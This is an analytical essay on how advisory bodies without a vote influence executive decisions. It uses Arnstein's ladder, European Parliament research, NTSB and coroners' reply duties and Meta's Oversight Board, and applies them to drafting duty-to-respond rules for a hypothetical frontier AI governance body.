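# Giving consultation real influence over executive bodies: rules from the UN, ICANN and the EU, and their use in frontier AI governance

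## What it means to be consulted without a vote

In consultation without a vote, an organisation gives a group the right to comment on a decision but leaves the decision to others. Universities, churches, companies, governments and most international organisations use it. The decision usually rests with a small organ, such as a board or council, called the *executive body* here. A *consultative body* here means an organ or group with a right to be heard on a decision but no vote on it.

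Fifteen of the United Nations' 193 member states sit on the Security Council. Under Article 31 of the UN Charter, any other member state may join a Council discussion, without a vote, when the Council considers that the matter specially affects that state's interests. The EU's AI Act of 2024 set up an advisory forum with a similar role, made up of companies, civil-society groups and academics. The forum gives opinions to the European Commission and to a board of member-state representatives, but its members have no vote in either.

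The separation is partly for convenience, because fifteen people can meet overnight and keep a secret more easily than 193 delegations can. It also reflects who has to carry out the decisions. Only a few states and companies can develop frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems, and these *capability holders* are unlikely to submit to an assembly in which everyone else could outvote them. But these systems affect far more states than the ones that build them, so there is a case for *universal consultation*, meaning consultation open to all states, including those that neither build nor host frontier AI. The UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance is one attempt at it.

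Executives have their own reasons to consult. In *The Power of Voice*, a doctoral thesis on the European Parliament, Varela (2002) describes how medieval English kings consulted their barons before raising a tax to learn how much they could expect to collect. Kings who listened grew stronger, but the barons forced regular parliaments on Henry III after he fell out with them. The central difficulty for a consultative body is that an executive can gain from a consultation, for example through a better forecast or quieter opposition, even if the advice changes nothing.

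### Influence and tokenism

*Influence* is a change in the executive's decision that would not have happened without the advice. *Tokenism* is consultation that has no prospect of changing the decision.

*A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (Arnstein, 1969) is the best-known account of tokenism. It ranks eight kinds of participation by how much power residents have over the result. Arnstein had been chief adviser on citizen participation to Model Cities, a US federal programme for poor urban neighbourhoods. She did not count the bottom two kinds, manipulation and therapy, as participation. In these, officials put residents on rubber-stamp committees or treat their poverty as a personal failing in need of a cure. Informing, consultation and placation come next, and Arnstein called all three tokenism. Residents can hear and speak, and under placation a few of them sit on a board, but officials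 keep the right to decide. The top three kinds are partnership, delegated power and citizen control, where residents bargain with officials, hold most of the seats or run the programme themselves.

A body with a voice but no vote can still influence a decision. Arnstein's ladder puts such bodies on its middle rungs and, taken literally, would class them all as token, but her own material includes a counterexample. In Denver, the planners of the Model Cities programme assumed that residents whom local shopkeepers overcharged needed consumer education. The residents replied that the same shopkeepers gave credit and advice, and were often the only people in the neighbourhood who would cash a welfare cheque. Planners and residents then agreed to drop the education scheme and create credit institutions instead. The residents had no vote on the matter, but they knew better than the planners how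 the scheme would affect their neighbourhood. States without frontier AI may be able to offer an AI body similar knowledge.

Arnstein objected that consultation alone gives no assurance that anyone will take the advice into account. Saying that the advice has no chance of success is a stronger charge, and it seems better to reserve the word "tokenism" for that. A meeting in New Haven, Connecticut, came close to tokenism in this sense. Officials had drafted a grant proposal without the residents and then called them together to discuss it. The officials ran the meeting, told the hundreds of people present that it was an example of participation in planning, and asked for a show of hands on whether anyone wanted a health clinic.

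The ladder has other limits. Arnstein acknowledged that neither the powerful nor the powerless are a single bloc, and she thought a realistic version might need 150 rungs. The ladder also ranks formal power rather than influence, so it does not show that a partner with half the seats may change very little, or that the Denver residents changed a good deal.

### Why attendance and acceptance prove little

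Organisations like to report how many people took part. Arnstein noted that officials measured participation by counting the people who came to meetings, took brochures home or answered a questionnaire, and New Haven was a success by that measure.

Counting the recommendations that an executive accepts can misstate influence for several reasons, though it looks like a better measure and scholars of the European Parliament relied on it for years. The simplest reason is that the executive may have already wanted to do what was recommended, in which case the advice had no influence.

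Advisers may also tone down their advice in advance. Arnstein described survey after survey in which poor mothers asked above all for small playgrounds. Most of them did not know what else was on offer, and they assumed they might get something if they asked for something small. She thought they might have ranked playgrounds lower if they had known that free health insurance was possible. A city that built every playground could still claim to have met the residents' top request.

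The count can also understate influence, because an executive that expects an objection may change its draft before anyone objects. Varela illustrates this with the EU's regional spending rules for 2000–2006. The Commission's early plan dropped the urban programme URBAN, Parliament protested, and the Commission put it back. If the Commission had foreseen the protest and kept URBAN in the plan, Parliament's influence would have been just as large, but there would have been no record of it. Parliament held a veto in that case, but the same measurement problem applies to bodies that are only consulted.

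One objection to counting amendments is that their origins are hard to trace. George Tsebelis, a political scientist and prominent defender of the method, answered this with a joke at a 1999 conference: "Paternity has always been difficult to determine." Even a perfect record of who proposed what would not show how much each amendment mattered, since a corrected date and a new licensing duty each count as one. Researchers have tried grading amendments by importance, but the result then depends on who does the grading.

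Proving that advice influenced a decision would require comparing the decision with what the executive would have done without the advice, which nobody observes directly. Drafts written before the consultation are the closest evidence, which is a practical reason to ask executives to publish them.

### When an executive follows advice it may refuse

Advice that an executive may lawfully ignore can still matter, because reading it may teach the executive something and because ignoring it may be expensive. A simple inequality brings these together. Let C be the cost of complying: how much worse the advised decision is than the executive's own draft, in the executive's eyes. Let R be the cost of refusing. The executive follows the advice when

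**R > C**

and R has roughly four parts:

R = time lost + damage to reputation + votes lost or needed + (chance of losing a lawsuit × the loss if that happens)

Information instead lowers C. If the advice persuades the executive that its draft was a mistake, C falls below zero and the executive complies even if refusing has no consequences for it. If C was already below zero before anyone gave advice, the executive also complies, but this is the coincidence described above, and the advice had no influence.

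This example and its numbers are invented. The board of an international AI body drafts a rule that developers must give 30 days' notice before releasing a frontier model. An assembly of all member states asks for 90 days. The board values its own draft at 100 and the assembly's version at 88, so it would lose C = 12 by accepting the change. If it refuses, it would lose 3 through delay and 2 through bad publicity. It needs no extra votes, so it would lose 0 on that count. Its lawyers estimate a 10 per cent chance that a tribunal would annul the rule, which would be a loss of 40. The expected loss from refusing is therefore R = 3 + 2 + 0 + (0.10 × 40) = 9. Because R is less than C, the board refuses.

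If the board must now publish its reasons, its loss from bad publicity rises to 4, and the chance of annulment rises to 15 per cent because the tribunal can look for flaws in those reasons. R, the total loss from refusing, is now 3 + 4 + 0 + 6 = 13. That is more than the 12 the board would lose by complying, so it gives way. Information could also change the board's decision, without any new rule. If the assembly shows that national regulators cannot read the safety tests in 30 days, the board might lower the value it places on its own draft from 100 to 94. It would then lose only 6 by complying, less than the original loss of 9 from refusing. Alternatively, a cautious assembly that anticipates the board's reasoning might ask for only 60 days, which would also lose the board 6, and get them. Its acceptance rate would then be 100 per cent, even though it had settled for half of what it wanted.

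Most rules for strengthening consultation raise one part of R:

- A *duty to respond*, which obliges the executive to answer advice, usually by a deadline, and a *reason-giving rule*, which obliges it to state why it departs from advice, make a refusal visible and open to challenge.
- A *rejection threshold* sets the share of executive votes needed to refuse advice. ICANN, the organisation that coordinates internet domain names, has one for some advice from governments.
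- A *suspensive veto*, the power to hold up a decision or send it back but not to block it for good, raises the cost in time.

The inequality is only a way to organize the comparison, and nobody can measure its terms. Their values also differ among the several people who make up an executive. Lawsuits are a threat mainly when an executive fails to listen. In the Isoglucose case of 1980, the EU's court annulled a measure because the Council of national ministers had not waited for Parliament's opinion. An executive that hears the advice, answers it and then refuses it has much less to fear from such a court. Reputation is probably the least certain term, since it depends on someone outside noticing the refusal and caring about it.

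### Varela's power of voice

Varela focuses almost entirely on information. The example is the EU's consultation procedure, in which the Commission proposes a law, Parliament gives a non-binding opinion and the Council decides. This was once the usual way of making EU law, but according to the University of Portsmouth it now survives in only a few areas, including competition law.

Varela argues that a body needs a legal right to pass on useful information because listening takes time and effort. Officials have to read a proposal, perhaps in translation, work out what it would do and compare it with the others they have received. At some point another proposal takes more effort to absorb than it is likely to be worth, and they stop reading, so some good ideas never reach the people who could use them. The *power of voice* is a legal claim to a hearing, which obliges the executive to give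 a proposal attention it would not otherwise have given. An expert committee that the Commission consults by choice has no such claim, and Varela classes it with the lobbyists.

The formal model has two stages. In the first, lobbyists with policy ideas decide which institution to approach. Write *m* for the cost to an institution of absorbing one more idea, *b* for the benefit to the institution and *l* for the benefit to the lobbyist. Lobbying continues until

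*m* = *b* + *l*

Beyond that point, another idea costs more than the institution and the lobbyist together gain from it. This cost, *m*, rises with each further idea and falls when an institution has more staff. The institution will bear only *b* of it, so the lobbyist has to cover the rest, *m* − *b*, which Varela calls the price of access. Lobbyists seldom cover it with money. Instead, they draft the amendment themselves or discuss it at a conference in an attractive place.

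In the second stage the institutions bargain using the ideas they have collected. The Commission proposes the idea it likes best among those that the Council would accept over existing law. Parliament then searches its own ideas for an amendment that both it and the Commission prefer to the original proposal and that the Council will still accept. If Parliament finds one, the Commission adopts it. In Varela's computer simulations, which placed the institutions' preferences at random, Parliament has some power on average with even one idea of its own, and that power tends to grow with the complexity of the issue. Lobbyists who cannot afford the Commission's price for access go to Parliament, which can pass their ideas on without paying. *Just a Lobbyist?* (Varela 2009), the later journal version, describes Parliament as an indirect channel to the Commission.

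The model may also explain why governments would create such a right. Up to a point, the Council does better when other institutions besides the Commission have ideas. A standing promise to consult also gives the consultative body a reason to invest in staff and expertise. Varela sees the same effect in the formal consultative status that the UN grants to some international interest groups.

The central result comes a little too easily. If the Commission has to absorb Parliament's idea, can do so without effort, and adopts it whenever it is an improvement, then it follows almost immediately that Parliament has some power. In the model, Parliament can use its voice to overcome the Commission's unwillingness to pay attention, but it can never move the Commission to a law that the Commission likes less than its own draft. In the inequality, voice lowers C but doesn't change R.

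Varela's dataset is large, but its evidence on consultation is indirect, because it records what Parliament's political groups bid for the post of rapporteur, not whether anyone took Parliament's advice. The rapporteur is the member who drafts Parliament's position on a bill, and groups bid for the post with points that each committee allotted by group size. The idea is that groups will bid more where Parliament has more power. The data cover 1,903 legislative procedures from 1989 to 1999, of which 1,483 fell under consultation. Groups spent an average of 0.53 points on consultation posts, compared with 1.05 on posts under co-decision, where Parliament had both a voice and a veto, and 1.09 on posts under assent, where it had only a veto.

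The gap between co-decision and assent isolates the effect of voice. After adjustment for the committee and the complexity of the file, the gap was in the direction Varela predicted, but it was significant only at the 10 per cent level in most versions of the analysis and not even at that level in the others. Varela concedes that this evidence is weak. The thesis also suggests that voice might be worth as much as a veto, because assent posts were not valued significantly more highly than consultation posts. But with only 92 assent cases, the sample may have been too small to show a difference.

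A survey of professional lobbyists appears to offer better evidence of Parliament's influence. On consultation files, they directed an average of 31 per cent of their effort at Parliament, whereas a powerless body should have attracted none. But that average comes from only seven cases, and lobbyists would court a body that can delay a law as readily as one with a claim to be heard.

The most persuasive evidence is a single case from 1993, when the Commission proposed a stricter ban on growth hormones in beef while a violent black market was supplying them to farmers. Parliament suggested requiring firms that dealt in the raw materials to keep a detailed register. The Commission had not thought to include one, but it accepted the suggestion, and the register became law in 1996. Delay by Parliament explains little here, since it gave its opinion within about seven months and the Council then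 took two more years. However, the case is an accepted amendment, a kind of evidence Varela distrusts elsewhere, and the Commission might have come up with a register on its own.

### Delay, or no power at all

*Bicameral Negotiations* (Tsebelis and Money, 1995) treats the French system, in which a bill shuttles between the two houses of parliament until they agree or a rule stops the exchange, as a bargaining game driven by impatience. A house that wants its law soon will make concessions to reach agreement, and the other house can demand them even if it would lose in the end. *The outcomes of intercameral bargaining* (Tsebelis and Money, 2009) measures impatience by the strength and breadth of the governing coalition. *The process of intercameral bargaining* (Tsebelis and Money, 2009) checks the assumption about impatience against six French laws passed between 1971 and 1981. Both are chapters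 of the 1997 book *Bicameralism*, cited here by their 2009 online publication date.

On this view, a consultative body needs to be able to delay the executive, but it need not know anything the executive doesn't. The strongest evidence for this in the European Parliament comes from *The Power to Delay* (Kardasheva 2009), which examined all 925 consultation proposals completed between May 1999 and April 2007. It found that Parliament could substantially influence the outcome through delay, depending on the type of issue, whether the Commission supported it, and whether it could link its opinion to a co-decision file. The role of Commission support fits Varela's account about as well as it fits delay, since the Commission would also support an amendment it had come to like. Linkage is a separate mechanism, in which Parliament uses its veto over one law to gain influence over another, and most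 consultative bodies have no veto.

Other scholars argue that non-binding opinions carry no power. Varela cites Bernard Steunenberg, who concluded in 1994 that Parliament does not affect the result under consultation because the other institutions only have to ask for its opinion, and Christophe Crombez, who called Parliament powerless. Crombez granted that Parliament can delay, but he left impatience out of his model and, as was common at the time, assumed that everyone already knew all the options. When R is zero and there is nothing to learn, the inequality gives the same result as his model. The conclusion is right for executives that are well informed and in no hurry, and some are. But it follows from the assumptions, so it is not evidence against either rival view.

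The three accounts lead to different expectations.

| Account | Where influence should be greatest | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| No power | Nowhere | Decisions that differ from earlier drafts because of the advice |
| Delay | Urgent files, with an impatient executive | Influence that persists when the consultative body cannot hold anything up |
| Voice | Complex files, with an executive short of staff and time | Concessions that the executive dislikes, or that contain nothing new to it |

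A firm deadline for opinions would test how much of a consulted body's influence comes from its power to delay. If the executive may decide without the opinion after, say, sixty days, the body gains little by delaying, and any remaining influence must have another source. The EU came close to this experiment in 1995, when its court ruled that Parliament may not indefinitely hold up files that the Council has marked urgent. Comparing urgent files from before and after that ruling would show how much of Parliament's influence had come from the threat of delay.

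The next revision of the rules, once the pressure has gone, would also help show why an executive made a concession. One that gave way to save time has every reason to reverse it, while one that learned something will keep it. Interviews and internal drafts could show whether officials had already considered and rejected the idea or had never come across it.

The evidence for delay as a source of influence is currently stronger than the evidence for Varela's account. Varela's account is more hopeful for a body that cannot delay decisions, but its data are weak. On either account, members of the consultative body have to agree on what they want, and they may not. *Punching Below Its Weight*, an article on EU policy during the migration and refugee crisis, describes how political controversy over the subject undermined Parliament's unity even under consultation.

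## Writing a duty to respond and give reasons

A duty to respond requires the executive only to answer the consultative body, and the executive keeps all of its power to decide. Executives therefore resist this duty less than the other rules, but it is easy to draft badly. If a clause only requires a board to "take account of" advice, nobody can tell whether the board has complied.

Much of the evidence comes from four systems. US federal agencies must publish most proposed regulations, take comments from anyone and answer the significant ones, a procedure called *notice and comment*. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents in the United States but cannot write safety rules, so it sends recommendations, which the Secretary of Transportation must answer. In England and Wales, a coroner who finds a risk of further deaths while investigating one must send a Prevention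 of Future Deaths report to whoever could act on it, and the recipient must reply. Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, answers recommendations from its Oversight Board, a panel of academics, former journalists and civil-society figures that reviews the company's decisions about users' posts. ICANN's board must also give governments reasons when it rejects their advice.

### The choices a drafter faces

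Under a duty to respond, someone has to decide which advice requires an answer. The Secretary of Transportation must answer every recommendation the NTSB addresses to the Secretary, which is manageable because the NTSB issues a limited number. Anyone can take part in notice and comment, so the agency must answer only "significant" comments. The agency decides which comments are significant, though a court may later disagree. A body that consults 193 states could borrow from both approaches by responding individually to anything the states adopt together and grouping its responses to points raised by single states.

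The more specific the advice, the more precise the response can be. According to the Chief Coroner's *Chapter 16*, a guide for coroners, a coroner may name a concern but may not recommend a remedy, which is for the recipient to choose. It is much harder to tell whether a hospital has accepted a concern about "communication" than whether a regulator has accepted a recommendation to fit an alarm.

The duty should fall on a named office. US law puts it on the Secretary of Transportation. Coroners instead write to whoever they believe may have the power to act, and under the guide, they should look for a sufficiently senior person. They may write to several organisations about one death, and each can then say the others are responsible. One report that still lacked a reply at the end of 2025 had gone to at least five bodies, including a government department and two medical royal colleges.

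A coroner's report requires a reply within 56 days, unless the coroner agrees to an extension. The US Department of Transportation's *DOT Order 2000.2* (2026) allows 90 days for an ordinary NTSB recommendation and 30 for an urgent one. In both systems the deadline runs from the day the advice arrives. This works for advice about a past accident, but for a pending decision, replying before the decision is made matters more than replying within a set number of days. An executive with 90 days to reply could decide on day 10 and reply on day 90. Notice and comment has no such deadline, but the agency must have its answers ready when it issues the final rule.

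US law on the NTSB is a good model for what a response should contain. Under the US Code's *Secretary of Transportation's responses to safety recommendations*, the Secretary must state whether the department will adopt a recommendation in full, in part or not at all, and give a timetable for whatever it adopts and reasons for whatever it refuses. Recipients of coroners' reports must likewise describe their action and its timetable, or explain why they propose none. The Chief Coroner's optional template, *Responses to a Report to Prevent Future Death* (2026), has a box in which recipients set out the coroner's concerns before answering them, which makes it harder to answer an easier question instead.

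Publishing replies lets outsiders judge them. The Chief Coroner's *Reports to Prevent Future Deaths (PFD reports)* sets a presumption that both reports and replies will be published online. Only the Chief Coroner may redact them, not the local coroner or the recipient. An AI body would benefit from the same rules, because some of its replies will involve security and the author of a reply should not decide what to cut from it.

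The systems differ most over who can act on a missing or empty answer. A court can set aside a US regulation if the agency ignored a significant comment. The NTSB grades replies and must explain to Congress why it has closed a recommendation after an unacceptable response. The Chief Coroner can publish the names of those who fail to reply, but can do little else. Meta answers the Oversight Board under a commitment that Meta itself made.

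### A weak clause and a strong one

Take the earlier invented example, in which the board wants 30 days' notice of a release and the assembly wants 90. A weak duty to respond might read:

> The Board shall give due consideration to the views of the Assembly and shall, where appropriate, inform the Assembly of the outcome.

A strong version of the same clause might read:

> 1. The Board shall answer every recommendation that the Assembly adopts in writing, within 60 days of receiving it, or within 14 days if the Assembly marks it urgent.
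> 2. If the recommendation concerns a measure that the Board has not yet adopted, the Board shall publish its answer before adopting the measure.
> 3. The answer shall quote the recommendation and state whether the Board accepts it in full, accepts it in part or refuses it. For each part it accepts, the Board shall give a completion date and name a responsible official. For each part it refuses, the Board shall give its reasons and address the Assembly's main evidence.
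> 4. The Board shall publish the recommendation and the answer together. An independent reviewer may remove passages that would endanger security and shall mark each removal.
> 5. If an answer is late or does not satisfy paragraph 3, the reviewer shall say so publicly, and the Board shall supply a proper answer within 21 days. The Board may not adopt the measure in the meantime.

Under the weak clause, the board could write that it had considered the assembly's views carefully and believed that 30 days struck the right balance. It could also decide that no answer was "appropriate" and send nothing. Either way, nobody could prove that it had broken the clause.

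The same sentence about balance would fail under the strong clause because it does not mention the assembly's evidence that national regulators cannot read the safety tests in 30 days. The board would have to dispute that evidence, perhaps by showing that regulators could manage with a summary, or accept it and explain why a faster release is worth the loss of scrutiny. Outsiders could then check the board's claim about regulators or challenge its reasons for accepting less scrutiny.

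The board can still refuse under the strong clause. Capability holders would probably resist paragraph 5, because a reviewer could delay a measure over the quality of a letter. A softer version would drop that paragraph's last sentence and rely on the public finding. The phrase "principal evidence" means the board need not answer every point, but it invites disputes about what counts as principal. The clause would also need an exception for emergencies, although US agencies have found such an exception the easiest way to avoid their own duty.

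### Replies that never arrive

The coroners' system imposes a duty to respond, with a deadline and required contents but no enforcement. Durran (2025), in *Report of the Chief Coroner to the Lord Chancellor*, counted 713 reports in 2024, up from 569 in 2023. The Ministry of Justice's *Coroners statistics 2025* (2026) gives a figure of 654 for 2025, equal to about 2 per cent of the inquests concluded that year. After sending a report, the coroner's only remaining legal power over it is to extend the deadline. Coroners may not chase a missing reply or ask for more detail when a reply is vague. They may write to tell the bereaved family that the recipient is in breach of the law, and copy the letter to the recipient. Durran defends the restriction by saying that coroners are "judges, not regulators", but acknowledges that some replies never come because there is no enforcement.

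Few replies are missing by the official count. When Durran's report came out in September 2025, 16 of the 713 coroners' reports from 2024, or about 2 per cent, still lacked at least one reply. The Chief Coroner's *Non-responses to Prevention of Future Death (PFD) reports* (2026) lists cases in which a coroner's office has confirmed that no reply has come. It has 25 entries for replies due in 2024, up to mid-December, and 12, 9 and 3 for the next three half-years, the last of which ended in June 2026. Since the first list covers almost a full year, the fall is from about 13 per half-year to 3. Publishing the names may have helped, since Durran received some of the overdue replies after the first list appeared.

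The lists may not be accurate. The Chief Coroner's policy is to remove an entry when the reply arrives, but the 2024 list still had 25 entries long after Durran had counted only 16 unanswered reports. Five of the 25 were for reports sent only to the Ministry of Justice, which is responsible for coroner policy.

Researchers who look for replies on the public website find far fewer:

- Richards (2024), in *Deaths in the NHS*, found published replies to 67 per cent of reports sent to the two best-performing ambulance services and 35 per cent of those sent to London's.
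- *Preventable deaths involving opioids in England and Wales, 2013–2022* covers 219 deaths, and fewer than half of the recipients had replied or had a reply online.
- *Deaths from cardiovascular disease involving anticoagulants* puts the rate at 51 per cent for National Health Service bodies, 29 per cent for government and 19 per cent for professional bodies. Only 38 per cent of the health service bodies' replies were on time, as a share of all the reports they received.

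These rates and the official 2 per cent measure different things. The official figure counts whole reports from a single recent year and treats a reply as missing only when a coroner's office confirms that it is missing. The researchers mostly count recipients, over earlier years, and treat a reply as missing if it is not on the website, even if the coroner received it. The official figure is probably the better guide to whether organisations now reply, and the researchers' figures are probably the better guide to whether the public could read the replies. Either way, a drafter should have the executive publish its own answers instead of relying on someone else to pass them on.

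### Replies that satisfy the adviser

The NTSB does follow up with the recipients of its recommendations. According to its *Annual Report to Congress 2025*, its recommendations staff reviewed 132 responses that year, made 138 follow-up calls and emails, and held 62 meetings with recipients and others. The staff propose a grade for each response, the NTSB's members approve it, and the NTSB, as the adviser, decides when a recommendation is closed. PHMSA, the federal regulator of pipelines and hazardous materials, shows the main grades for open recommendations on its *Aviation Recommendations* page. They include "acceptable response", "acceptable alternate response" and "unacceptable response".

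The NTSB cannot compel anyone to follow its recommendations, yet its record looks very good. In 2025 it closed 113 recommendations as acceptable and 12 as unacceptable, an acceptance rate of 90 per cent. An older AVweb article, *…And NTSB Struggles To Resolve Safety Issues*, reported a success rate of almost 82 per cent for the more than 12,100 recommendations that the NTSB had made since 1967.

But the 90 per cent figure covers only closed recommendations. If an agency sends an unsatisfactory answer and the NTSB keeps pressing, the recommendation stays open and is not counted. The NTSB's figures for federal transport agencies and the US Coast Guard show how many such recommendations there are.

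| Recipient | Closed as acceptable in 2025 | Closed as unacceptable in 2025 | Open with an unacceptable response at the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) | 9 | 6 | 60 |
| National Highway Traffic Safety Administration | 5 | 0 | 62 |
| Federal Railroad Administration | 5 | 0 | 38 |
| US Coast Guard | 9 | 1 | 11 |
| Other Department of Transportation bodies | 8 | 0 | 26 |
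| Total | 36 | 7 | 197 |

The highway safety agency has a perfect record on closed recommendations but has answered 62 open ones unacceptably. The recommendations in the last column have built up over many years, so it would be wrong to combine them with the other columns into a single rate. Still, 197 is more than five times the number these bodies closed acceptably in 2025. That was a slow year, though, as the NTSB's acceptable closures from all recipients have averaged 188 a year since 2021.

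The FAA's record over a longer period is less favorable. InvestigateTV's *Up in the Air* reviewed the 1,396 recommendations that the NTSB had sent to the FAA since 2000 and found that nearly a quarter had either been closed with an unacceptable response or been replaced by a new recommendation after a later crash. That figure may overstate the refusals, because a replaced recommendation was not always rejected.

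A duty to respond is of limited use, even if the executive answers promptly, when the remedy also needs money or legislation from someone else. The NTSB met this limit after an airliner and an army helicopter collided near Washington in January 2025, killing 67 people. It issued urgent recommendations that March, and the Secretary of Transportation acted on them immediately. The NTSB issued 50 more when it finished its investigation in early 2026. Six months later it complained that the country was no closer to closing many of the serious safety gaps. Congress had left for its summer recess without passing a final bill.

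Meta's record has a different counting problem. The Oversight Board's rulings on individual posts bind the company, but its policy recommendations do not. Meta had responded to 326 recommendations by the end of 2025 (Turner, 2026, *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board*). Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) states that the company has committed to "implementing or exploring the feasibility of implementing" 80 per cent of them. Because Meta can explore a recommendation and then decide against it, this figure counts all replies that were not refusals and may include recommendations that Meta never adopts.

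The Oversight Board's *2024 Annual Report* (2025) uses a stricter count. It includes recommendations that Meta has fully or partly implemented and checks them against published information. Mr Branding's blog post *Meta Oversight Board Marks Five Years, Will Review Account Decisions in 2026* (2025) puts that share at 75 per cent of more than 300 recommendations in December 2025, but does not separate full from partial implementation. An appendix to Meta's report for the second half of 2025 lists 21 recommendations as complete, 49 as in progress, 17 as long term and 2 as having no further updates. This shows that Meta can class many recommendations as "in progress", but the low share of completed ones is weak evidence about all 326, because the 89 listed are presumably those still active in that period.

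Some of the changes were substantial. Meta ended what amounted to a blanket ban on using the Arabic word "shaheed", often translated as "martyr", to refer to people on its list of dangerous individuals. It also began giving users more specific notices when it removed their posts after a government complaint. Both changes follow specific recommendations or guidance from the Oversight Board, though nobody knows what Meta would have done without the advice.

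However, the same arrangement did not cover one of Meta's largest recent decisions, which was to replace its third-party fact-checkers with notes written by users. Geo News' *Facebook's 'supreme court' reflects on five years of mixed results* (2025) reports that the Oversight Board called the change hasty in April 2025. Meta had already made the decision by then, and a duty to respond does not make an executive ask for advice before it acts.

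Meta answers every recommendation from its Oversight Board, although no regulator enforces its promise to do so, while some British public bodies ignore their statutory duty to answer coroners' reports. One likely reason is that Meta deals with the same panel regularly and in public, whereas a care home may only ever receive one coroner's report. The board of an AI body would be in Meta's position, so it would probably reply. The larger risk is that its replies would lack substance.

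### Answers that a court may read

Under notice and comment, American courts also review the agency's reply to comments. This goes further than the Isoglucose case, in which the EU's court asked whether Parliament had given its opinion. In *Ohio v. EPA* (2024), the Supreme Court suspended enforcement of a federal air pollution plan against the states and companies challenging it. Commenters had questioned whether the plan would still make sense if some states dropped out, and the Court thought that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had probably failed to give a reasoned answer. Such review raises two terms in the earlier inequality, the chance of losing a lawsuit and the likely loss.

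The Environmental Data and Governance Initiative's *What Happens to a Public Comment After It Is Submitted* describes how industry and large environmental groups send the EPA long, detailed comments, both to persuade the agency and to prepare for a lawsuit in case it ignores them.

Drafts change a good deal after publication. Leahey's *Only One-Third of Proposed Regulatory Obligations Survive to the Final Rule* counts individual clauses that state what someone must, must not or may do. Earlier studies usually compared whole documents, which can look much the same even after a regulation's most important duty has been removed. Leahey's figure is strong evidence that many proposals are still open to change when the public sees them. It is weaker evidence that comments influence the outcome, because an agency may also rewrite a draft after pressure from the White House or a change of government.

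Some commenters also have more influence than others. A study of rules from the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial markets regulator, found that companies, large investors and professional associations were more likely than small investors to see their preferences in the published text. *Who Really Shapes SEC Rules?*, a summary of the study on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, cautions that the regulator could have good reasons for siding with them. But we would expect the same pattern if agencies gave the most careful answers to those who can afford to sue.

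US law also lets agencies avoid the duty altogether by skipping prior comment for "good cause", such as an emergency. *Access Denied* (Minovi, 2025), a report for the advocacy group Union of Concerned Scientists, found that six science agencies had bypassed notice and comment for 182 of roughly 600 final rules, or about 30 per cent, issued in the first six months of the second Trump administration. Some of those may have been lawful uses of an exception. Agencies often ask for comments afterwards instead. The GAO, the audit office of Congress, reviewed major rules from 2013 to early 2025 and found that agencies had requested comments on 99 per cent of interim final rules, which they issue without proposing them first. But persuading an agency to change a rule already in force is harder than persuading it to change a draft.

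A stricter duty to answer gives an executive more reason to use the emergency exception. The strong clause above should therefore let the board act before answering only in a defined emergency. Any measure the board takes this way should expire after a few months, and the board should have to answer in full before renewing it.

### Boilerplate, and reasons written afterwards

A common objection to a duty to respond and give reasons is that executives decide first and then write reasons that would fit almost any decision. *Deliberative Rulemaking* (Wagner, West and colleagues, 2021) describes a long-running American dispute about this. Some scholars think notice and comment is mostly for show because the outcome is already settled, while others believe comments inform rules, even if participation is far from inclusive.

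The coroners' evidence supports the objection. Baker, Norris and colleagues (2023), in *Organisational learning, or organised irresponsibility?*, read 210 replies to reports about deaths related to mental health. Organisations tended to reply in general terms without addressing the coroner's specific points. They cited existing policies, which had not prevented the death, and tried to shift the blame. Mitu, Elsayed and colleagues (2026), in *Does Regulation 28 Prevent Future Deaths?*, reviewed eight studies and found similar concerns recurring year after year, with no clear sign that the reports prevent deaths.

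These replies come from a system in which no official can reject an inadequate answer, so they are a poor guide to what would happen under a stricter rule. The NTSB's 197 unacceptable responses show that grading does not necessarily prevent poor replies, but anyone can look up which agencies gave them. A fair test would apply Baker and colleagues' method to replies graded by the NTSB, or to agencies' answers in rulemaking, to see whether the same evasions are as common.

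Reasons written after the decision are a separate problem. Since the Supreme Court's *Chenery* decision of 1943, American courts have judged a rule on the reasons the agency gave when it acted, so the agency's lawyers cannot invent better ones in court. But officials can still settle the outcome in private and write a careful explanation before they publish the rule.

Defenders of reason-giving reply that the main effect comes earlier, during drafting. Officials will avoid proposing what they cannot defend if they know they will have to defend it in public, before someone who can reject the defence. In the example of the AI body, suppose that the assembly would accept a draft of 80 days but would answer anything shorter with a demand for 90, and that 80 days would lose the board 10. Without a reason-giving rule, the board drafts 30 days and refuses the demand, which loses it 9. With the rule,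 refusing loses it 13 and giving way loses it 12, so it does best to write 80 days into its first draft, and no record shows that the rule changed the decision.

There is some evidence of this kind of anticipation. EDGI describes the EPA using comments to try to predict whether a final rule will bring lawsuits. The coroners' system rewards anticipation directly, because an organisation that has removed the danger by the end of the inquest usually avoids a report. But the EPA does this after its proposal is public, and organisations facing an inquest are trying to avoid a report more than preparing their reasons. Leahey's data also begin with the published proposal, so they cannot show whether anticipation happens earlier. A better test would compare an executive's internal drafts from before and after it became subject to a rule requiring it to give reasons.

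The defenders' reply is persuasive where a bad answer has consequences, as it does in American courts. Where R barely changes, the reply is weak and the objection is largely right. Even a court is a weak check on decisions that rest more on judgement than on facts, because a competent official can usually write a respectable justification for either side.

### Recognising an empty response

An assessor comparing the advice with the answer can look for several signs. The first three come from Baker and colleagues' findings.

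- The answer would fit a different recommendation equally well. Covering up the title and trying to guess what the advice was about is a quick test.
- It relies on a policy that was already in force when the problem arose, without explaining why the policy will work better now.
- It passes responsibility to another body, with no sign that the other body has accepted it.
- It accepts the advice but has no completion date and no responsible official, or it promises only to "explore" or "keep under review".
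- It answers a milder version of the advice. A request for 90 days' notice becomes a request for "adequate" notice, which the board is happy to support.
- It does not mention the main evidence behind the advice.
- The executive had already adopted or announced the decision when it wrote the answer.
- The same advice comes back a year or two later, although the executive recorded it as accepted.

One of these signs alone does not necessarily make a reply empty, since an existing policy is sometimes the right answer and another body is sometimes responsible. The board can also refuse a recommendation and still answer the assembly properly, for example by replying that regulators in twelve countries read comparable tests within 20 days and publishing the figures. A board that welcomes the recommendation and promises to reflect on it has not answered, even if it later counts the recommendation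 as accepted.

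## Making advice harder to reject: ICANN and its government committee

The best-known rejection threshold is at ICANN, whose Board has needed at least 60 per cent support since 2016 to reject advice on which governments agree. This usually requires at most one more vote than a simple majority. Governments gain more from the negotiations that come with the threshold than from the threshold itself.

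### The Board and the Governmental Advisory Committee

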